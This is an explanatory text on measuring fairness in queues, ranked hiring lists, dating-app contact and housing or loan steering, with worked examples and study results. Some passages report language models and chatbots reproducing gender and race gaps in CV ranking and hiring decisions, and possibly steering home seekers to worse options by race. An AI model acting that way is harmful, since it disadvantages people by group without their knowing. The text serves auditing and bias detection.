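In the simplest case, two people arrive together, each needs one hour of service, and there is one server. Both are present during the first hour, so each is owed half an hour. The person served first gets the full hour, which is half an hour more than they were owed, and the other person gets nothing, which is half an hour less. During the second hour only the other person is left, and they get the full hour they are owed, so the final balances are +0.5 and −0.5 hours.

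Balances always average zero across the whole queue, so Raz and colleagues use the average squared balance to measure overall unfairness and each group's average balance to show which groups gain. Suppose pairs like this, each with one person from Group A and one from Group B, arrive all day without overlapping. If the server always takes A first, Group A averages +0.5 and Group B averages −0.5. If the server takes A first in half the pairs and B first in the other half, both groups average zero. The average squared balance is 0.25 in both cases, so it can't show alone whether the server favors one group.

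It can also miss harm to a small group. If the square root of the average squared balance is six minutes, a group making up 5% of arrivals could still be as much as 26 minutes behind its due on average.

This measure assumes that everyone present has equal need, so an auditor of a triage system should calculate it separately for each urgency level. Raz and colleagues also proved that if the order of service ignores how long jobs take, people with longer jobs get better balances. Under first come, first served, a group whose members need an interpreter could therefore look favoured just because its appointments last longer. Raz, Avi-Itzhak and Levy showed in *Locality of reference and the use of Sojourn time variance* that the spread of waiting times, which may seem a simpler measure, also reflects differences between busy periods, which are unrelated to the order of service.

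All these measures test the fairness of the queue, which *Quantifying Fairness in Queuing Systems* (2008) distinguishes from fairness in general. A queue with no slips can still order people by a biased score.

### Queue jumps in two American emergency departments

*Sociodemographic Disparities in Queue Jumping for Emergency Department Care* (Sangal, Su and colleagues, 2023) counted slips and skips in 314,763 visits to two emergency departments at one American medical centre between July 2017 and February 2020. The departments' usual rule was to take the most urgent patient next and, among equally urgent patients, whoever had arrived first. The researchers called any departure from this rule an unexplained queue jump.

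In 28.8% of visits, someone who was less urgent, or equally urgent but had arrived later, went ahead of the patient at least once. In 22.7% of visits, the patient went ahead of someone who was more urgent, or equally urgent but had arrived earlier. The table gives the shares for each group, calculated from the study's counts, and the researchers' estimates adjusted for urgency, age, staffing, crowding and other factors.

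| Patients | Passed over at least once | Went ahead of someone | Times passed over, adjusted | Odds of going ahead, adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 25.1% | 25.0% | comparison group | comparison group |
| Black | 30.2% | 20.8% | 5% more | 6% lower |
| Hispanic | 33.7% | 21.1% | 5% more | 13% lower |
| Private insurance | 30.5% | 24.2% | comparison group | comparison group |
| Medicaid | 32.4% | 20.2% | 11% more | 19% lower |

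Medicaid is the public insurance programme for people on low incomes. After the same adjustments, Spanish speakers were passed over 6% more often than English speakers. An approval audit would have detected little of this. If never being passed over counts as the favourable outcome, 74.9% of white patients and 66.3% of Hispanic patients got it. That is an impact ratio of 0.89, which passes the four-fifths rule.

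The adjusted gaps are modest, and some queue jumps were probably justified. The records don't show whether a patient got worse in the waiting room or a relative pressed the staff. Two-thirds of the patients who went ahead of someone more urgent were in the least urgent level studied, perhaps because departments often treat minor cases in a separate area. An auditor who treats the department as one queue could mistake this for queue jumping.

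The gaps could also be larger than the study found. Sangal and colleagues assumed that triage levels were unbiased, but they note that if staff underrate the urgency of some groups, the real harm is greater. They also left out the busiest 1% and the quietest 1% of the data because extreme conditions could distort averages. When they included all the data, the main results held, but patients passed over for someone less urgent were no longer significantly more likely to leave before their care was complete.

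Among 10,634 very urgent arrivals, such as suspected strokes and gunshot wounds, the researchers found no significant link between social group and being passed over. They suggest that fixed protocols leave staff less room for bias. The smaller number of cases would also make a gap of 5% hard to detect.

### Sudden demand in English emergency departments

A patient who waits longer may be less ill in ways that the records don't show. *Disorderly Queues*, a working paper published by the University of York, tries to avoid this problem by using unexpected crowding. Francetic and colleagues calculated the usual number of daily visits to each of 135 emergency departments for each month and day of the week, from April 2017 to March 2018. On days that were busier than usual, the mix of patients hardly changed, but staff had longer queues to reorder. If one group's waits grew more than other groups'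 on those days, hidden differences in illness would be an unlikely explanation.

For each patient, the researchers counted how many of the people treated before that patient had joined the queue earlier and how many had joined later. The second count is the number of slips. A high first count can mean that the patient had few skips. The researchers allowed for age, diagnosis, how the patient arrived and time of day.

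The average patient waited 64 minutes between assessment and treatment, behind ten earlier patients and five later ones. The table shows how these figures differed between groups and how much a surge added. A surge means that visits exceeded the expected number by one standard deviation, a measure of how much daily visits usually vary. An asterisk marks a figure that could easily be due to chance.

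| Comparison | Extra wait, minutes | Extra earlier patients treated first | Extra later patients treated first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women and men, ordinary day | 1.5 | 0.19 | 0.18 |
| Added by a surge | 0.1 | 0.04 | 0.03 |
| Poorest and richest areas, ordinary day | 1.3 | 0.18 | 0.14 |
| Added by a surge | 0.2* | 0.15 | 0.06 |
| Black and white patients, ordinary day | 0.7* | 0.10* | 0.10* |
| Added by a surge | 0.1* | 0.21 | 0.03* |
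| Asian and white patients, ordinary day | 0.6* | 0.15 | 0.06* |
| Added by a surge | −0.2* | 0.19 | −0.01* |

A surge added about six minutes to the wait for men and white patients, so all the gaps between groups are small by comparison. Francetic and colleagues describe the effects as very mild.

During a surge, black and Asian patients had more earlier arrivals treated ahead of them than white patients did, by about one extra person in every five visits, but they did not suffer more slips. Staff may have moved white patients up the queue more often, but hospital size could also explain the difference. A surge of one standard deviation adds more people to the queue at a large city hospital than at a small one, so if black and Asian patients use large hospitals more, they would have more people ahead of them even if staff treated everyone alike. The waits of black and Asian patients did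 not differ significantly from those of white patients, although a group made up of Chinese patients and patients of other backgrounds waited about 40 seconds longer. The effect on black and Asian patients' places in the queue appeared mainly in hospitals with a medium share of such patients.

The study of treatment times covers 10.5 million visits, and the study of assessment times covers 11.9 million. The visits missing from the treatment study presumably include patients who left before treatment. If those patients came more often from the groups that waited longer, the real gaps were wider than the study measured.

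### Four tests of equal waiting

An auditor also has to choose a figure to sum up each group's waits and decide how large a gap to accept. Liu and colleagues, whose paper appeared in September 2026, compare four tests. Each requires two groups to be roughly equal on one of these figures:

- the mean wait
- the share of people served within a target time
- the 90th percentile, which is the wait that one person in ten exceeds
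- the average of the longest tenth of waits

The tests can give conflicting results. Suppose the target is a wait of 30 minutes. All 100 members of Group A wait 30 minutes, while in Group B, 92 people wait 20 minutes and eight wait 145.

| Test | Group A | Group B | Group that looks worse off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean wait | 30 minutes | 30 minutes | neither |
| Served within the target | 100% | 92% | B |
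| 90th percentile | 30 minutes | 20 minutes | A |
| Average of the longest tenth | 30 minutes | 120 minutes | B |

The mean wait suits a service where every extra minute does about the same harm. The average of the longest tenth of waits is better when the main danger is a few very long waits, as with patients whose illness triage software misses. The target test ignores how far a wait exceeds the target, so with a 30-minute target, a 31-minute wait and a ten-hour wait count as the same failure.

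Tests of long waits need more records because they depend on few people. Liu and colleagues show this for two groups whose waits follow the same pattern, except that everyone in one group waits a fixed time longer. The mean, the 90th percentile and the average of the longest tenth all differ between the groups by that fixed time, but chance affects them to different degrees. The table applies their reasoning to two common patterns of waits and gives the number of records each test needs as a multiple of the number needed for the mean. For the target test, the accepted difference in shares corresponds to the same gap in minutes.

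| Test | Waits in a bell-shaped pattern | Exponential waits (many short, a few very long) |
|---|---|---|
| Mean wait | 1 | 1 |
| Served within a target that half of people meet | 1.6 | 1 |
| 90th percentile | 2.9 | 9 |
| Average of the longest tenth | 3.7 | 19 |

Checking a target that 90% of people should meet takes as many records as estimating the 90th percentile, because both depend on the same part of the distribution of waits. In Liu and colleagues' simulated emergency department, 5,000 samples were enough to pick the best fair policy with 85% reliability when fairness meant equal mean waits, but not when it meant equal 90th percentiles or equal averages of the longest waits.

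The number of records needed also depends on how close the true gap is to the gap the service tolerates. It is proportional to the inverse square of the distance between them, so halving that distance requires four times as many records.

Suppose a service tolerates a gap of up to 10 minutes between two groups' mean waits, and waits in each group have a standard deviation of 60 minutes. The auditor wants no more than a 5% chance that the measured gap falls on the wrong side of the limit. If the true gap is 5 minutes, the auditor needs about 780 records from each group. If it is 8 minutes, the auditor needs about 4,900 from each, and if it is 9 minutes, about 19,500. A true gap of 11 minutes also requires about 19,500, because it too is 1 minute from the limit.

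Liu and colleagues tested the effect in a simulation with 12 policies, where the best fair policy's gap was just within the allowed limit. With a limit of 0.1025, the two best methods picked that policy more than 70% of the time after 10,000 samples. With a limit of 0.098, closer to the policy's true gap, no method exceeded 70%.

These record counts are valid only if people's waits are independent of one another. In a real queue, one slow afternoon delays everybody, so a thousand waits from ten days contain much less information than a thousand waits from a thousand days. Liu and colleagues treat each simulated day as a single observation. An auditor can similarly estimate uncertainty by randomly resampling whole days instead of individual people.

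People who are still waiting also limit which tests an auditor can use. In the two-group example, Group B's survival curve had fallen only to 42% after four weeks, so the auditor could not yet calculate that group's mean wait, 90th percentile or average of the longest tenth. They could still compare the shares of each group served within four weeks, or within any shorter target.

Liu and colleagues recommend choosing the test, the tolerated gap and the amount of data together. An auditor should do this before looking at the results, because choosing afterwards makes it possible to pick a test that the service passes. With 300 records from each group, the auditor in the ten-minute example could not reliably tell a true gap of 9 minutes from one of 11. The auditor should then report the result as inconclusive, and the service would need to collect more records to show that it had met its limit.

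## Measuring who gets attention in a ranked list

Service records show when a patient's wait ended. Few hiring systems record whether a recruiter looked at the fortieth name on a list, so an auditor of a ranked list usually has to estimate each person's exposure from their positions.

### How to calculate exposure

Each place in a list has a *position weight*, the share of readers who look at it. A person may hold different positions in different lists, because the software updates its scores or gives each reader a different order. The calculation therefore uses the probability of each position:

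- a person's exposure = the sum, over all positions, of (probability that the person holds the position × the position's weight)

Researchers without data on readers often weight each position with a standard curve, 1 / log2(1 + position), which comes from a common measure of search quality. First place gets a weight of 1 and third place gets 0.5. An applicant who comes first in 60% of lists and third in the other 40% has an exposure of 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.5, or 0.8. A group's exposure is the average of its members' exposures.

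### Six applicants for one job

A small difference in scores can become a large difference in attention. In an example from *Fairness of Exposure in Rankings* (Singh and Joachims, 2018), six people apply for a software engineering job. Each has a relevance score, the share of employers who would find that person relevant. The three men score just above the three women, so a list in order of relevance puts all the men first.

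| Position | Applicant | Relevance | Position weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Man | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| 2 | Man | 0.79 | 0.63 |
| 3 | Man | 0.78 | 0.50 |
| 4 | Woman | 0.77 | 0.43 |
| 5 | Woman | 0.76 | 0.39 |
| 6 | Woman | 0.75 | 0.36 |

Average exposure is 0.71 for the men and 0.39 for the women. The women get 45% less exposure, although their average relevance is only about 4% lower.

Singh and Joachims put the women's shortfall in exposure at 30%. That is close to the gap as a share of all exposure in the list, of which men receive 64.5% and women 35.5%, a difference of 29 percentage points. An auditor who compares the groups directly, as the impact ratio does, should report that women receive 45% less exposure than men. The impact ratio is 0.55, far below the four-fifths threshold.

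The relevance scores may be biased. Singh and Joachims note that the gap of 0.03 could come from 3% of employers being biased against women, a problem they set aside. Any rule that allocates exposure by relevance would pass that bias on.

### Three rules for sharing exposure

Singh and Joachims set out three constraints that a ranking could meet:

- *demographic parity*: the groups have equal average exposure
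- *disparate treatment*: each group's average exposure is in proportion to its average relevance
- *disparate impact*: each group's average click rate is in proportion to its average relevance, where a person's click rate is their exposure multiplied by their relevance

The names "disparate treatment" and "disparate impact" are misleading. Disparate impact in American law depends partly on whether a rule has a sufficient justification, which the click-rate constraint doesn't test. A ranking can also break the "disparate treatment" constraint without anyone having used race or sex to produce it. Researchers don't use the terms consistently either. In their survey *Fairness in Ranking*, Zehlike, Yang and Stoyanovich (2022) apply "disparate impact" to methods that ignore merit.

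The method lets the order vary to find a ranking that meets a constraint. It sets up a table with a row for each applicant and a column for each position, and each cell holds the probability that the applicant gets that position. Every row and column must add up to 1. *Linear programming*, a standard optimisation technique, then finds the probabilities that make the list most useful to employers while meeting the constraint. Usefulness is the sum of each applicant's relevance multiplied by their exposure.

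Employers need to see an ordinary list, so a second step splits the table of probabilities into such lists, each with its own probability. For six applicants, this takes at most 26 lists. The software then draws one list for each employer using those probabilities. Singh and Joachims suggest tying the draw to the employer's identity, so that an employer who repeats a search sees the same order.

Two lists are enough to give men and women equal exposure. Both alternate men and women, one starting with a man and the other with a woman, and a coin toss decides which list to use. The next table shows the effect of each constraint in the example.

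| Order | Men's average exposure | Women's average exposure |
|---|---|---|
| By relevance alone | 0.71 | 0.39 |
| Equal exposure | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| Exposure in proportion to relevance | 0.56 | 0.54 |
| Clicks in proportion to relevance | 0.55 | 0.55 |

To give exposure in proportion to relevance, the software would put a man first 57% of the time. The click-rate constraint produces almost the same result as equal exposure because relevance varies little among the men or among the women. When Singh and Joachims ran the example with slightly different scores, equal exposure lowered the list's usefulness by only about 0.4%.

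The loss in ranking quality can be much larger. Singh and Joachims also consider women with relevance scores of 0.03, 0.02 and 0.01, against about 0.8 for the men. Equal exposure would still alternate men and women, so about every second applicant would be unsuitable. Exposure in proportion to relevance would give the women about one-fortieth of the men's exposure. No order of six people can do that, because even in the bottom three places the women would get more than half as much exposure as the men under the standard curve. The system could meet the constraint only by leaving the women off some lists.

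### Where the position weights come from

Singh and Joachims suggest replacing the standard curve with position weights measured in an experiment. In their model, readers click on a listing if they look at it and find it relevant. The software randomly shows the same listing in first place to some readers and in fifth place to others. Its relevance is the same in both places, so any difference in clicks must come from position. Suppose 300 of 1,000 readers click on the listing in first place and 120 of another 1,000 click on it in fifth. The weight of fifth place is 120/300, or 0.4 times that of first place. The experimenter repeats this with many listings.

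Readers may click on the first result simply because they trust the software, so a click experiment could overstate the attention that first place gets.

Eye-tracking measures attention more directly. A camera follows the reader's eyes, and the weight of a position is the share of readers who look at it. Unlike clicks, this counts readers who look at a listing and decide against it. But these studies usually involve few volunteers, who may not read a list as a busy recruiter would. If the hiring software records which files recruiters open, those records may be the best evidence.

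A listing that stands out from its neighbours, such as an academic paper with far more citations than the others on the page, draws more attention than its position suggests. The usual position-based weights are then wrong for the whole list, and software that learns from clicks will overestimate how relevant the listing is. Heuss, Sarvi and de Rijke discuss this problem in *Fairness of Exposure in Light of Incomplete Exposure Estimation* (2022). They knew of no study that had estimated exposure in lists like these, and their method tries to avoid showing such lists. A profile photo or a "top applicant" badge could have the same effect in a recruiter's list.

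### How the weights change the result

With the same six applicants in the same order, the gap depends heavily on how far down the list employers read.

| How employers read | Men's average exposure | Women's average exposure | Women's divided by men's |
|---|---|---|---|
| All read all six | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Standard curve | 0.71 | 0.39 | 0.55 |
| Attention is 1 / position | 0.61 | 0.21 | 0.34 |
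| Half of those still reading stop after each place | 0.58 | 0.07 | 0.13 |
| All stop after three | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The choice of weights can change which group looks worse off. Suppose a list of six has members of Group A in places 1, 5 and 6, and members of Group B in places 2, 3 and 4. Under the standard curve, Group A gets 12% more exposure than Group B. If employers read only the first four files, Group B gets three times as much as Group A.

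The standard curve also falls slowly in long lists. It assigns the candidate in 150th place 14% as much attention as the one in first place, which seems implausible for a recruiter who has an hour to review two hundred names.

The median-score test gave a perfect ratio of 1.0 for the vacancy with 100 applicants, but every member of Group B ranked below the first 20 members of Group A. If the standard curve applies down to place 50 and readers stop there, Group B gets 63% as much exposure as Group A. This result depends heavily on the weights, so an auditor should calculate exposure with at least two plausible sets and report any change in the conclusion.

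### Averaging over many lists

A single ranked list can't give equally relevant applicants equal exposure, because one of them has to come first. Under the standard exposure curve, the second of two such applicants gets 37% less exposure than the first. Randomizing the order is fair only on average, so if one employer looks once, one applicant still gets the better place.

Asia Biega, Krishna Gummadi and Gerhard Weikum (2018) proposed *amortised* fairness, which measures attention over a series of lists. As Singh and Joachims describe it, the method calculates the whole series of rankings with the aim of making each individual's total exposure proportional to their relevance. If the two equal applicants take turns at the top over ten vacancies, each gets an average exposure of 0.82.

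An auditor of such a system adds up each person's exposure and relevance over the same lists from a given period, then compares the two totals. Lists for the same vacancy tend to resemble each other, so the auditor should estimate uncertainty by resampling whole vacancies instead of single lists.

Adding up attention can hide differences in what it is worth. Suppose men come first in 50 searches for well-paid jobs and women come first in 50 searches for badly paid ones. The totals are equal, but the women got most of their attention from employers who pay less. The auditor should therefore compare exposure separately for each kind of job. The period over which attention is added up also matters, since an applicant who needs work this month gains little from a high place next year.

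### Tests on the first places

A simpler approach is to count who reaches the first *k* places, such as the first 10. Pelegrina and Pelissari (2026), in *A fairness-aware extension of Stochastic Multicriteria Acceptability Analysis for ranking*, define one such measure as the share of the disadvantaged group that reaches those places minus the other group's share. Zero means the shares are equal. The measure needs no position weights, but it ignores the order within the first *k* places, and chance can easily produce a gap when *k* is small.

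*FA\*IR* (Zehlike, Bonchi and colleagues, 2017) uses a statistical test to account for chance. Suppose half of a very large pool of applicants are women. In a fair ranking, each place would be like a coin toss between a man and a woman, so men would fill all of the first four places about 6% of the time. If the auditor treats anything with a probability of 10% or less as suspicious, the first four places must include at least one woman, the first seven at least two, the first nine at least three and the first twelve at least four. When a list falls short, the method moves up the highest-scoring woman who does not yet have a place.

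A ranking can pass this test and still give women much less attention. If women are half of the pool but hold only places 4, 7, 9 and 12 in the first twelve, the list meets every minimum, yet they get only 26% of the exposure in those places under the standard curve.

*hyperFA\*IR* (Cartier van Dissel, Martin-Gutierrez and colleagues, 2025) showed that the coin-toss test is also too lenient when the pool is small. Coin tosses are independent, but an employer who has already listed seven of ten men has only three left to list. Suppose ten men and ten women apply, and three women reach the first ten places. Coin tosses would produce three women or fewer 17% of the time, so the list passes at the 10% level. Drawing names at random from the 20 applicants would do so only 9% of the time, so the list fails. The corrected test uses this second calculation, the *hypergeometric* distribution. The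 two calculations start to differ noticeably once the first k places cover more than about a tenth of the pool.

Each additional place checked in a list also adds a chance of a false alarm. Cartier van Dissel and colleagues solve this by shuffling the candidates many times. They record the most suspicious result at any place in each shuffled list, then set the threshold so that only 10% of the shuffles would fail. With 100 candidates, 30 of them from the protected group, each check needs a threshold of 1.59% instead of 10%.

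Both tests were run on students at an elite university, ranked by grades. In one cohort, every woman was in roughly the top 70% of the list, so only men ranked below that. The corrected test flagged this cohort, but the coin-toss test didn't. The result may only mean that the women had better grades, since neither test measures merit.

### Gaps between groups and within them

Groups can get equal average exposure while their members get very different amounts. The coin toss equalises the groups' average exposure among the six applicants, but the highest-scoring woman still gets 2.2 times as much exposure as the lowest-scoring one, even though their relevance differs by only 0.02. Singh and Joachims acknowledge this problem and suggest treating each person as a separate group where it matters.

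*Unpacking Provider Exposure Unfairness* measures the two kinds of gap separately, using the *generalized entropy index*, a measure of inequality from economics. In one version of the index:

- inequality = (the average of (exposure ÷ mean exposure)² − 1) ÷ 2

The index is zero when everyone has the same exposure. To measure inequality between groups, the auditor replaces each person's exposure with their group's average and recalculates the index. The rest of the original total is inequality within groups.

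| Order of the six applicants | Total inequality | Between men and women | Among men and among women |
|---|---|---|---|
| By relevance | 0.080 | 0.042 | 0.038 |
| Alternating, with a coin toss for first place | 0.060 | 0 | 0.060 |

Alternating men and women removes the gap between the groups but increases inequality within them. In the original order, the women were all near the bottom, where the weights are similar. When a woman can come first, the women's weights differ more.

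The index has a sensitivity setting, separate from the position weights. The formula above uses a setting of 2, which emphasises people with a lot of exposure, while a setting near 0 emphasises those with very little. The study compared eight methods for making recommendations fairer to suppliers, using data on video games, products from an online shop and beers. With one recommendation system on the beer data, FairRec had the least inequality at a setting of 0.5, while SDRO had the least at 1 and 2. In the online shop, another method improved the Gini coefficient, a standard measure of inequality, but worsened the index at a setting of 0 from 9.5 to 13.2.

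The split between within-group and between-group inequality also depends on how the researcher defines the groups. In the video games data, grouping publishers by catalogue size put most of the inequality within groups, while grouping them by how often people had played their games usually put much more of it between groups. These were businesses and their products, so audits of people may produce different patterns. Researchers should still choose the groups and settings before seeing the results, as with tests of waiting times.

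People who never appear on any list need a separate count. At a setting of 0, the index divides by each person's exposure, which is impossible when that exposure is zero. The researchers add a tiny constant to avoid this, but the constant affects the result. The share of each group with no exposure is easier to interpret.

### Matched CVs

An exposure gap doesn't show why one group ranks lower. An auditor can test whether personal details affect the order by using the method of the triage studies and changing only the signals of, say, sex or age in a CV. In August 2026, Yashwant, Dubey and colleagues did this in *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking Systems*, with software similar to what recruiters use to match applicants to jobs. Most of the researchers work for ManpowerGroup, a staffing company.

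In one study, language models wrote CVs without personal details for 100 fictional candidates. The models then made nine versions of each, with different combinations of sex, French or North African names, age, distance from the workplace, languages and disability. Another program scored each CV by how closely its content matched each of five jobs.

Changing details in the CVs moved candidates an average of 4.3 to 5.3 places in a list of 100. The largest average move was for CVs that described older women with French names, a disability, a home near the workplace and no language except French. The results still looked good on the usual measures. The researchers calculated an impact ratio from the share of the original top ten who stayed in the top ten after the change. It ranged from 0.84 to 0.92 across the nine versions, so all of them passed the four-fifths rule. Average scores moved by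 less than 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1.

Moving five places changes a candidate's exposure a great deal near the top of the list and very little further down. Under the standard curve, falling from 1st to 6th place reduces exposure by 64%, while falling from 50th to 55th reduces it by about 2%. Only 1.6% to 3.2% of candidates moved into or out of the top ten, so much of the movement was probably in the middle of the list.

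The test has a serious weakness as a measure of discrimination because the researchers ranked each version of the CVs only against other CVs of the same version. If the software took the same number of points from every disabled candidate, they would all keep their places and the researchers would find no difference. An auditor could check for this by putting one altered CV into a list of unaltered ones and seeing whether it falls. The auditor should also reword some CVs without changing any personal details, to measure how far candidates move because of rewording alone. Yashwant and colleagues ran their test only once, on invented CVs and not on a system in use, and they say it needs repeating before anyone relies on the results.

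Their review of earlier work includes two studies of language models in hiring. Kyra Wilson and Aylin Caliskan (2024) found that models used to search CVs reproduced many of the gender and race gaps seen in older hiring software. Haozhe An and colleagues (2024) found that changing only the name in a request could shift a model's hiring decision. Yashwant and colleagues also warn that a language model being tested on ranking candidates may rank text higher if a model of the same family wrote it. They recommend using one family to write the CVs and another to score them.

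### When attention is unwelcome

All these measures treat exposure as a benefit, but a high place can also be a burden. Leshchikova and colleagues measure that burden for the AI agents that start conversations on a dating app:

- unwanted contact per head = share of the group contacted × share of those contacts that are unwelcome

Suppose the agents contact women and men at the same rate, 10 in every 100. If 34% of the contacts with women and 20% of those with men are unwelcome, women get 1.7 times as much unwanted contact per person. The ratio in the survey data is close to this when the agents contact a tenth of each group, and the imbalance shrinks as they contact more people.

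| Share of all users contacted | Women's contact rate divided by men's, if agents contact the most willing users | Women's contact rate divided by men's, if unwanted contact is equal | Women's unwanted contact divided by men's, if contact rates are equal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.54 | 0.70 | 1.69 |
| 25% | 0.66 | 0.83 | 1.29 |
| 50% | 0.80 | 0.91 | 1.13 |

Equal contact rates lower the share of contacts that are welcome by only 0.2% to 2.3%. These figures come from what people said they would accept, not from how they reacted to real contacts.

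Less accurate predictions can make contact rates look fairer while increasing women's unwanted contact. In a simulation based on the survey, Leshchikova and colleagues doubled the random error in the scores that predict women's willingness. More women who did not want contact then scored above the cut-off by chance. Women's contact rate rose from 0.62 to 0.90 times men's, but their unwanted contact rose from 0.73 to 1.61 times men's.

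## Testing whether people are steered to worse options

A ranked list includes even the applicants near the bottom, but steering may leave no record, because people don't apply for options nobody has shown them and so are never refused.

Suppose a bank's chatbot advises 100 customers from Group A and 100 from Group B, all of whom qualify for both a cheap loan and an expensive one. It suggests the cheap loan to 80 people in Group A and 40 in Group B, and the expensive loan to everyone else. Each customer applies for the suggested loan, and the bank approves them all. Both groups have a 100% approval rate on both loans, so the impact ratio for approvals is 1.0. But only 40% of Group B got the cheap loan, compared with 80% of Group A, so the ratio for getting the cheap loan is 0.5.

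To calculate that second ratio, the auditor needs a record of what the chatbot suggested and a list of everyone who qualified. An auditor who has neither can still test the service by posing as a customer.

### How a matched-pair test works

In a *matched-pair test*, two testers who differ in one trait make the same request, and the auditor compares what each is offered. Matched CVs test rankings in the same way. Housing investigators have used such tests for decades, and the US Supreme Court has let testers sue over false answers even though they never meant to rent or buy.

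1. The auditor chooses the trait, such as race, and decides in advance which difference between the testers' offers will count as worse treatment.
2. The auditor gives both testers the same income, savings, family size and wishes, and trains them to ask the same questions.
3. A coin toss decides which tester goes first.
4. Each tester writes down every option the agent mentions or shows, without knowing what the other tester heard.
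5. The auditor compares the number of options, their quality, their price and their location.
6. The auditor repeats this with many agents and counts how often each group did better.

Tossing a coin to decide which tester goes first matters because a home may go to someone else between the two visits. Macaulay Honors College's *Discrimination Against Racial and Ethnic Minority Homeseekers* describes an American test in which a Hispanic tester reached an office two hours after the other tester and was told that nothing was available. The reason could have been discrimination, or the flat could have just been taken. If the Hispanic tester goes first in about half the pairs, the effect of timing evens out.

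Auditors need to compare the locations of the homes separately. If an agent shows each tester five homes at similar rents, but the white tester's homes are all in white districts and the black tester's are all in black ones, counting the homes will show no difference. Auditors can compare the poverty rate, school results and racial make-up of the areas each tester saw.

### Fifty pairs

Suppose an auditor runs 50 paired tests. In 30 of them, the two testers get equally good offers. In the other 20, the tester from Group A gets the better offer 15 times and the tester from Group B gets it five times.

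The 30 equal pairs don't show which group agents favour. If agents favour neither group, each of the other 20 pairs is like a coin toss. Twenty tosses have 1,048,576 possible sequences, of which 21,700 (2.1%) have 15 or more heads and just as many have 15 or more tails. A split at least as uneven as 15 to 5 would therefore happen by chance about 4% of the time. This calculation is the *sign test*.

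If one more pair had gone the other way, the result would have been much weaker, since chance produces a split of 14 to 6 or more uneven about 12% of the time. A test with 50 pairs can also miss real discrimination. If agents favour Group A in three-quarters of the cases where they treat the testers differently, at least 15 of 20 such cases will favour A only about 62% of the time. With 100 pairs, 40 of them treated differently, the auditor would find a significant result about 90% of the time.

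An auditor who tests number, quality, price and location separately has four chances of a false alarm. At the usual 5% threshold, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 19% if the four measures are unrelated. The auditor should therefore name the main measure before the first tester goes out.

Agents favoured Group A in 30% of all pairs and Group B in 10%, a net difference of 20 percentage points. Both the 30% and the net figure are needed to describe the gap. The 30% probably overstates discrimination against Group B, because agents favoured Group A by accident in some of those pairs. The net figure can understate it, because it subtracts every pair in which an agent favoured Group B, including any where the agent did so deliberately.

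### The latest national housing test

HUD has published four national matched-pair studies of racial discrimination in housing, in 1977, 1989, 2000 and 2012. For the latest, the Urban Institute, a research organisation, ran 8,000 paired tests in 28 metropolitan areas, according to The Habitat Group. In each, two equally qualified testers of different races asked about recently advertised homes. The researchers compared the testers' success in getting an appointment, hearing about homes and seeing them.

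HUD's *Housing Discrimination* reports that minority home seekers were generally as likely as white ones to get an appointment and hear about at least one available home. The differences came later, in how many homes they heard about and saw. The table gives these numbers for minority testers as a percentage of the numbers for white testers. The figures for renters come from HUD, and those for buyers come from NLIHC's *HUD Study Finds that Minorities Still Face Unequal Treatment from Housing Providers*.

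| Testers | Homes they heard about | Homes they saw |
|---|---|---|
| Black renters | 88.6% | 95.8% |
| Black buyers | 83% | 82.3% |
| Asian buyers | 84.5% | 81.2% |

Hispanic renters were told about 12.5% fewer homes than white renters, while Hispanic and white buyers did not differ significantly. An audit that checked only whether each caller got an appointment would have found no problem anywhere in the housing market. Every figure in the table would also pass the four-fifths threshold used in hiring, if it were applied to housing.

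The study probably understates discrimination, as its co-author Margery Turner said when it came out, according to BlackAmericaWeb's *Housing Discrimination* (2013). The testers were clearly well qualified, and an agent may treat someone with a patchy credit record much worse. Turner and her colleagues also warned that victims can hardly ever detect this treatment, so enforcement can't depend on complaints.

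Pitingolo and Ross, two housing researchers, discuss whether the tests may miss people whom agents exclude before any appointment, and whether the net figure is too low because agents systematically keep some homes from white testers. The second concern is a serious problem for measuring steering. If an agent hides four homes in a black district from the white tester and four in a white district from the black tester, both see the same number and the net difference is zero. Macaulay Honors College quotes an agent who advised a white tester against South Albuquerque because it had "too many Hispanics". With advice like that, the white tester sees fewer homes, but the city stays segregated.

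The figures are now 14 years old and describe human agents. No comparable national test exists for the advice chatbots give people about where to live.

### When the agent is a chatbot

Testing a chatbot is cheaper than testing an estate agent because one person can write both requests. Samad and colleagues ran such a test, changing only the home seeker's stated race.

Chatbots often answer the same question differently each time, so the auditor should also send some pairs of identical requests. The auditor should then compare which side gets the better list, as well as how often one list is better. Suppose one request gets a better list in 18 of 50 identical pairs, and in 20 of 50 pairs where the race changes. Those totals alone suggest that race makes almost no difference. But if the better lists split 9 to 9 in the identical pairs and 15 to 5 in favour of white home seekers in the others,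 the model is suggesting worse places because of race.

Asking one question about Chicago a thousand times gives a precise result for that question only. The auditor should vary the city, the budget and the wording, and estimate uncertainty by resampling whole questions instead of individual answers. Each request also needs a fresh account, because a chatbot with memory may carry details from one test conversation into the next.

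Few people state their race when they ask for help finding a flat, but a name, a dialect or a mention of a local church may suggest it. A chatbot that behaves well when race is stated could still react to these hints, so they need separate test pairs. For jobs, the auditor can compare the advertised pay of the vacancies the chatbot suggests, and for loans, the interest rates and fees it suggests to two people with identical finances.

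A chatbot might also treat a stated race as a wish to live among people of that race. To rule this out, the auditor can give both home seekers the same explicit wishes, such as a rent below $1,800, a half-hour commute and good schools. If the suggestions still differ by race, those wishes can't be the reason.

### Pairing adverts instead of people

Steering also happens before anyone asks for anything, when a social media platform chooses who sees an advert for a job or a home. On Facebook the advertiser defines an audience, and software at Meta, Facebook's owner, decides which members of it actually see the advert. Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, explain that adverts compete for each opening in an auction, and the one with the highest total value wins:

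- total value = advertiser's bid × estimated action rate + quality score

The *estimated action rate* is Meta's prediction of how likely a user is to do what the advertiser wants, such as clicking. Small differences in this rate can affect who sees an advert. Suppose a haulage firm bids 10 for each user, its advert has a quality score of 0.05, and the best rival advert has a total value of 0.22. If Meta predicts that 2% of men and 1.5% of women will click, the firm's total is 0.25 for men and 0.20 for women. The advert wins every auction for a man and loses every auction for a woman, although the firm asked for both. With many rivals of different strengths, the advert would win some auctions for women, but a smaller share than for men.

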